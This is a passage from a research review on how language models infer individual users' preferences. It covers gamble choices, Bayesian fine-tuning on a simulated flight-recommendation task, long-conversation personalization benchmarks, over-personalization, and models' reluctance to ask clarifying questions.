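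In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payout. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from this rule. None of the leading models closely matched people's choices, and the highest correlation with them was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

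The newer reasoning models follow the payout rule about as closely as GPT-4o did when it reasoned, and training seems to be part of the reason. Ge and colleagues found that open models with extra training in mathematical reasoning made choices much closer to the payout rule than versions without it. Models with such training usually also write out more reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from habits learned in training or from the extra computation. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the computation by turning reasoning on and off, and also found that models' choices were more consistent with expected-utility theory when they reasoned.

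Reasoning doesn't make models less sensitive to every cue that might sway a person, though. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard and a premium version of a product after reading a line about the purchase. The average model picked the premium version more than twice as often when the line suggested pleasure as when it suggested a practical errand. Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to the line, and reasoning didn't reliably reduce sensitivity in the four models where it was tested. This counts against the idea that the models are sensitive because they do too little computation.

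Some of that sensitivity may not be an error. A shopper who says she has earned a treat hints at what she wants, and that remark raised premium choices by 248% compared with its practical counterpart. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account reveals much less about her, and raised premium choices by only 36%.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that the cause lies in training. It claims that models treat the human behaviour described in their training text as a sign of what people prefer even when it isn't one, and that they copy a bias even when the text calls it a bias. If so, this is a serious fault in a model that infers what people want, because it would take many accounts of people failing to save for retirement as evidence that they don't want to save.

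### Learning from five flights

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a simulated traveller to test whether a model learns about an individual as evidence accumulates, which none of the earlier experiments shows. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The traveller has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature and chooses the flight with the highest weighted sum. Excluding the traveller whose weights are all 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible travellers.

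Suppose a traveller has a weight of −1 for price and −0.5 for duration, and doesn't care about a flight's other features. A flight with price 0.2 and duration 0.8 scores −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6, and one with price 0.6 and duration 0.1 scores −0.65, so she takes the cheaper one. An exact Bayesian observer rules out every set of weights under which she would have taken the other flight, then recommends the flight that scores highest under the average of the remaining weights.

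The exact observer picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, where guessing would achieve 33%. Untrained language models did far worse and mostly learned little after the first round:

| Observer | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
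| Exact Bayesian observer | 58% | 81% |

Qiu and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure in Gemma 2 9B, a small model. Giving it thirty rounds instead of five left its accuracy at 37%, so it wasn't just learning slowly. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy only to 39%. Even when the researchers supplied the exact observer's conclusions about the traveller, the model picked the right flight only 38% of the time. A separate program that chose flights from the model's stated beliefs was right 48% of the time, so the model had inferred some of what the traveller wanted, and much of the failure lay in turning preferences into a recommendation. The step-by-step test is weak evidence about models trained to reason at length, which Qiu and colleagues leave for future work.

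The untrained models also began with general assumptions about travellers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, assumed that people wanted cheap, short and early flights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option as a simple heuristic. This heuristic works badly for the simulated travellers, who are as likely to want expensive flights as cheap ones. But when 500 real people chose flights, the untrained models did well from the start, because most people do like cheap flights. They still didn't improve with further rounds, so they would have kept making wrong predictions for anyone with unusual tastes.

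### Training on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on 6,240 five-round conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, it recommended whatever the exact Bayesian observer would have guessed, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The hotel and shopping columns give accuracy after five rounds on tasks the training didn't cover.

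| Training | Flights, one round | Flights, five rounds | Hotels | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Right answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Training on the Bayesian observer's guesses worked better than training on the right answers for all three models, probably because the right answers depend on facts the model can't see. Two travellers may make the same first choice and then want different flights in the second round, so a model trained on right answers has to learn two different replies to the same history. The observer makes the same guess for both travellers, so its guesses show what to conclude from the available evidence.

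This is amortized inference, since an hour of training per model replaces a calculation over 624 travellers at every step. The shopping results matter most here because the exact calculation wasn't available for that task. It used real products with long descriptions, and it is hard to list all the preferences a shopper might have.

With real travellers, the models trained on guesses improved from round to round and did better than those trained on right answers, though they beat the untrained models in only some model families. They also beat the exact observer. People's choices didn't always fit their stated preferences, and the exact observer doesn't allow for mistakes, so a single careless choice makes it permanently rule out the person's true weights.

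Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside the trained models to find out why the two kinds of training differ. The version of Gemma trained on guesses matched the exact observer's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. The errors of the version trained on guesses were mostly near misses. When it disagreed with the exact observer, it gave an average probability of 52% to the observer's second choice and only 17% to the observer's last choice.

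Tsvilodub and colleagues trained simple predictors to read each model's beliefs about the traveller from its internal activity, then calculated which flight was best according to those beliefs. The model trained on guesses recommended flights about as well as was possible given its beliefs. The model trained on right answers had less accurate beliefs and did not use all the information in them. When the researchers copied beliefs from the first model into the second, the second agreed with the exact observer more often, but still less often than the first.

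### Hints in long conversations

Outside experiments, users may reveal what they want or need while asking for help with something else, and they seldom rank three options five times in a row. For example, someone who asks an assistant to polish an email may mention in it that she is allergic to pollen. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests preferences expressed with different degrees of indirectness, from those a user mentions in passing to those a user hints at with a rhetorical question or develops over several conversations.

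*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer a user's preferences from past conversations. It includes 1,000 simulated users with more than 20,000 preferences in total, most of which they reveal only indirectly. After a long history of conversations, the user makes a request, and the model either picks from four reasonable replies, only one of which suits that user, or writes its own. OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat picked the right reply 45.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

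Average accuracy across the models, all from OpenAI, was 48.9% for preferences that match a stereotype of the user's background, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that go against the stereotype. It was only 17.5% when the models had to tell someone else's preferences from the user's own, as when a user pastes in a friend's message.

The models' overreliance on what is typical of a group looks more like a wrong assumption that an individual is probably like the group than a sensible response to limited capacity. Limited capacity could explain such overreliance, as in Taylor-Davies and Quillien's simulations. But Jiang and colleagues' results don't support that explanation, because accuracy didn't improve significantly when they cut the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations.

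Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is reasoning, partly because GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which reason well, did best. This is weak evidence, because those models differ from the others in more than their reasoning. A stronger result is that training made a large difference to a model with only 4 billion parameters. The researchers rewarded it for replies that suited the user, and in one version also trained it to keep notes of at most about 2,000 tokens on each user.

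| Model | Picks the right reply | Writes a suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Small trained model, reads the whole history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Small trained model, reads only its notes | 55.2% | 60.7% |

The notes save computation only if the assistant uses them more than once. To write them, the model reads the 32,000-token history in eight parts and rereads its notes before each later part, for a total of at most about 46,000 tokens. Each request then requires reading 2,000 tokens instead of 32,000. Users can also read and correct the notes, which they can't do with a model's internal activity.

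The small model's lead over GPT-5-Chat probably overstates how well it would understand real people. GPT-5 generated both the training conversations and the test, so the small model could learn how GPT-5 tends to drop hints about invented users. GPT-5-Chat was not trained on those conversations. It is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

### Using an inference, or asking instead

A model can infer a preference correctly and then apply it where it doesn't belong. For example, it might add jokes to a letter of condolence because the user likes them in his work emails. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) attributes such mistakes to a bias towards applying preferences when a model writes its reply directly. It compares replying directly with a method in which the model first decides, for each past conversation, whether to apply or suppress the preference it reveals.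 On this view, a better estimate of the user's sense of humour wouldn't help, because the model still wouldn't decide whether the preference applies.

Language models could settle many doubtful cases by asking the user, but they rarely do. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models typically answered more than 95% of questions. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only for about 5% of ambiguous questions. The study also found that models can recognise ambiguity, so they are more likely to be answering out of habit than failing to notice it. However, these questions were factual, and models might behave differently when the user's preferences are unclear.

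Models do better when the task is to find out what someone wants. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that they can generally uncover hidden preferences through conversation, although success varied a lot across its three tasks and GPT-4o simulated the user. A model also has to work out which preferences to ask about. *PrefDisco* (2025) makes this a separate step because only a few of a user's many possible preferences matter for any one request.

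A model that asks many questions may still not ask the right ones. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) looked at robot plans that didn't fit a person's goals. Mistral Small asked six questions on average, compared with four for Qwen 3.5 and two for Gemma 4. Most of the questions were about how the plan served the goal, and fewer than a fifth of Qwen's were purely about what the goal was. Questions about the plan can expose a mismatch with the goal, but a model that is wrong about the goal may ask about the wrong mismatch.

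If models' reluctance to ask questions is a habit, training should be able to change it. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that simulates the rest of the conversation after each possible question, scores the question by the accuracy of the final answer, and trains the model to ask only when it needs to. But the users are simulated too, and if they always know what they want, the model will learn to overestimate how much it can find out by asking people who haven't made up their minds.
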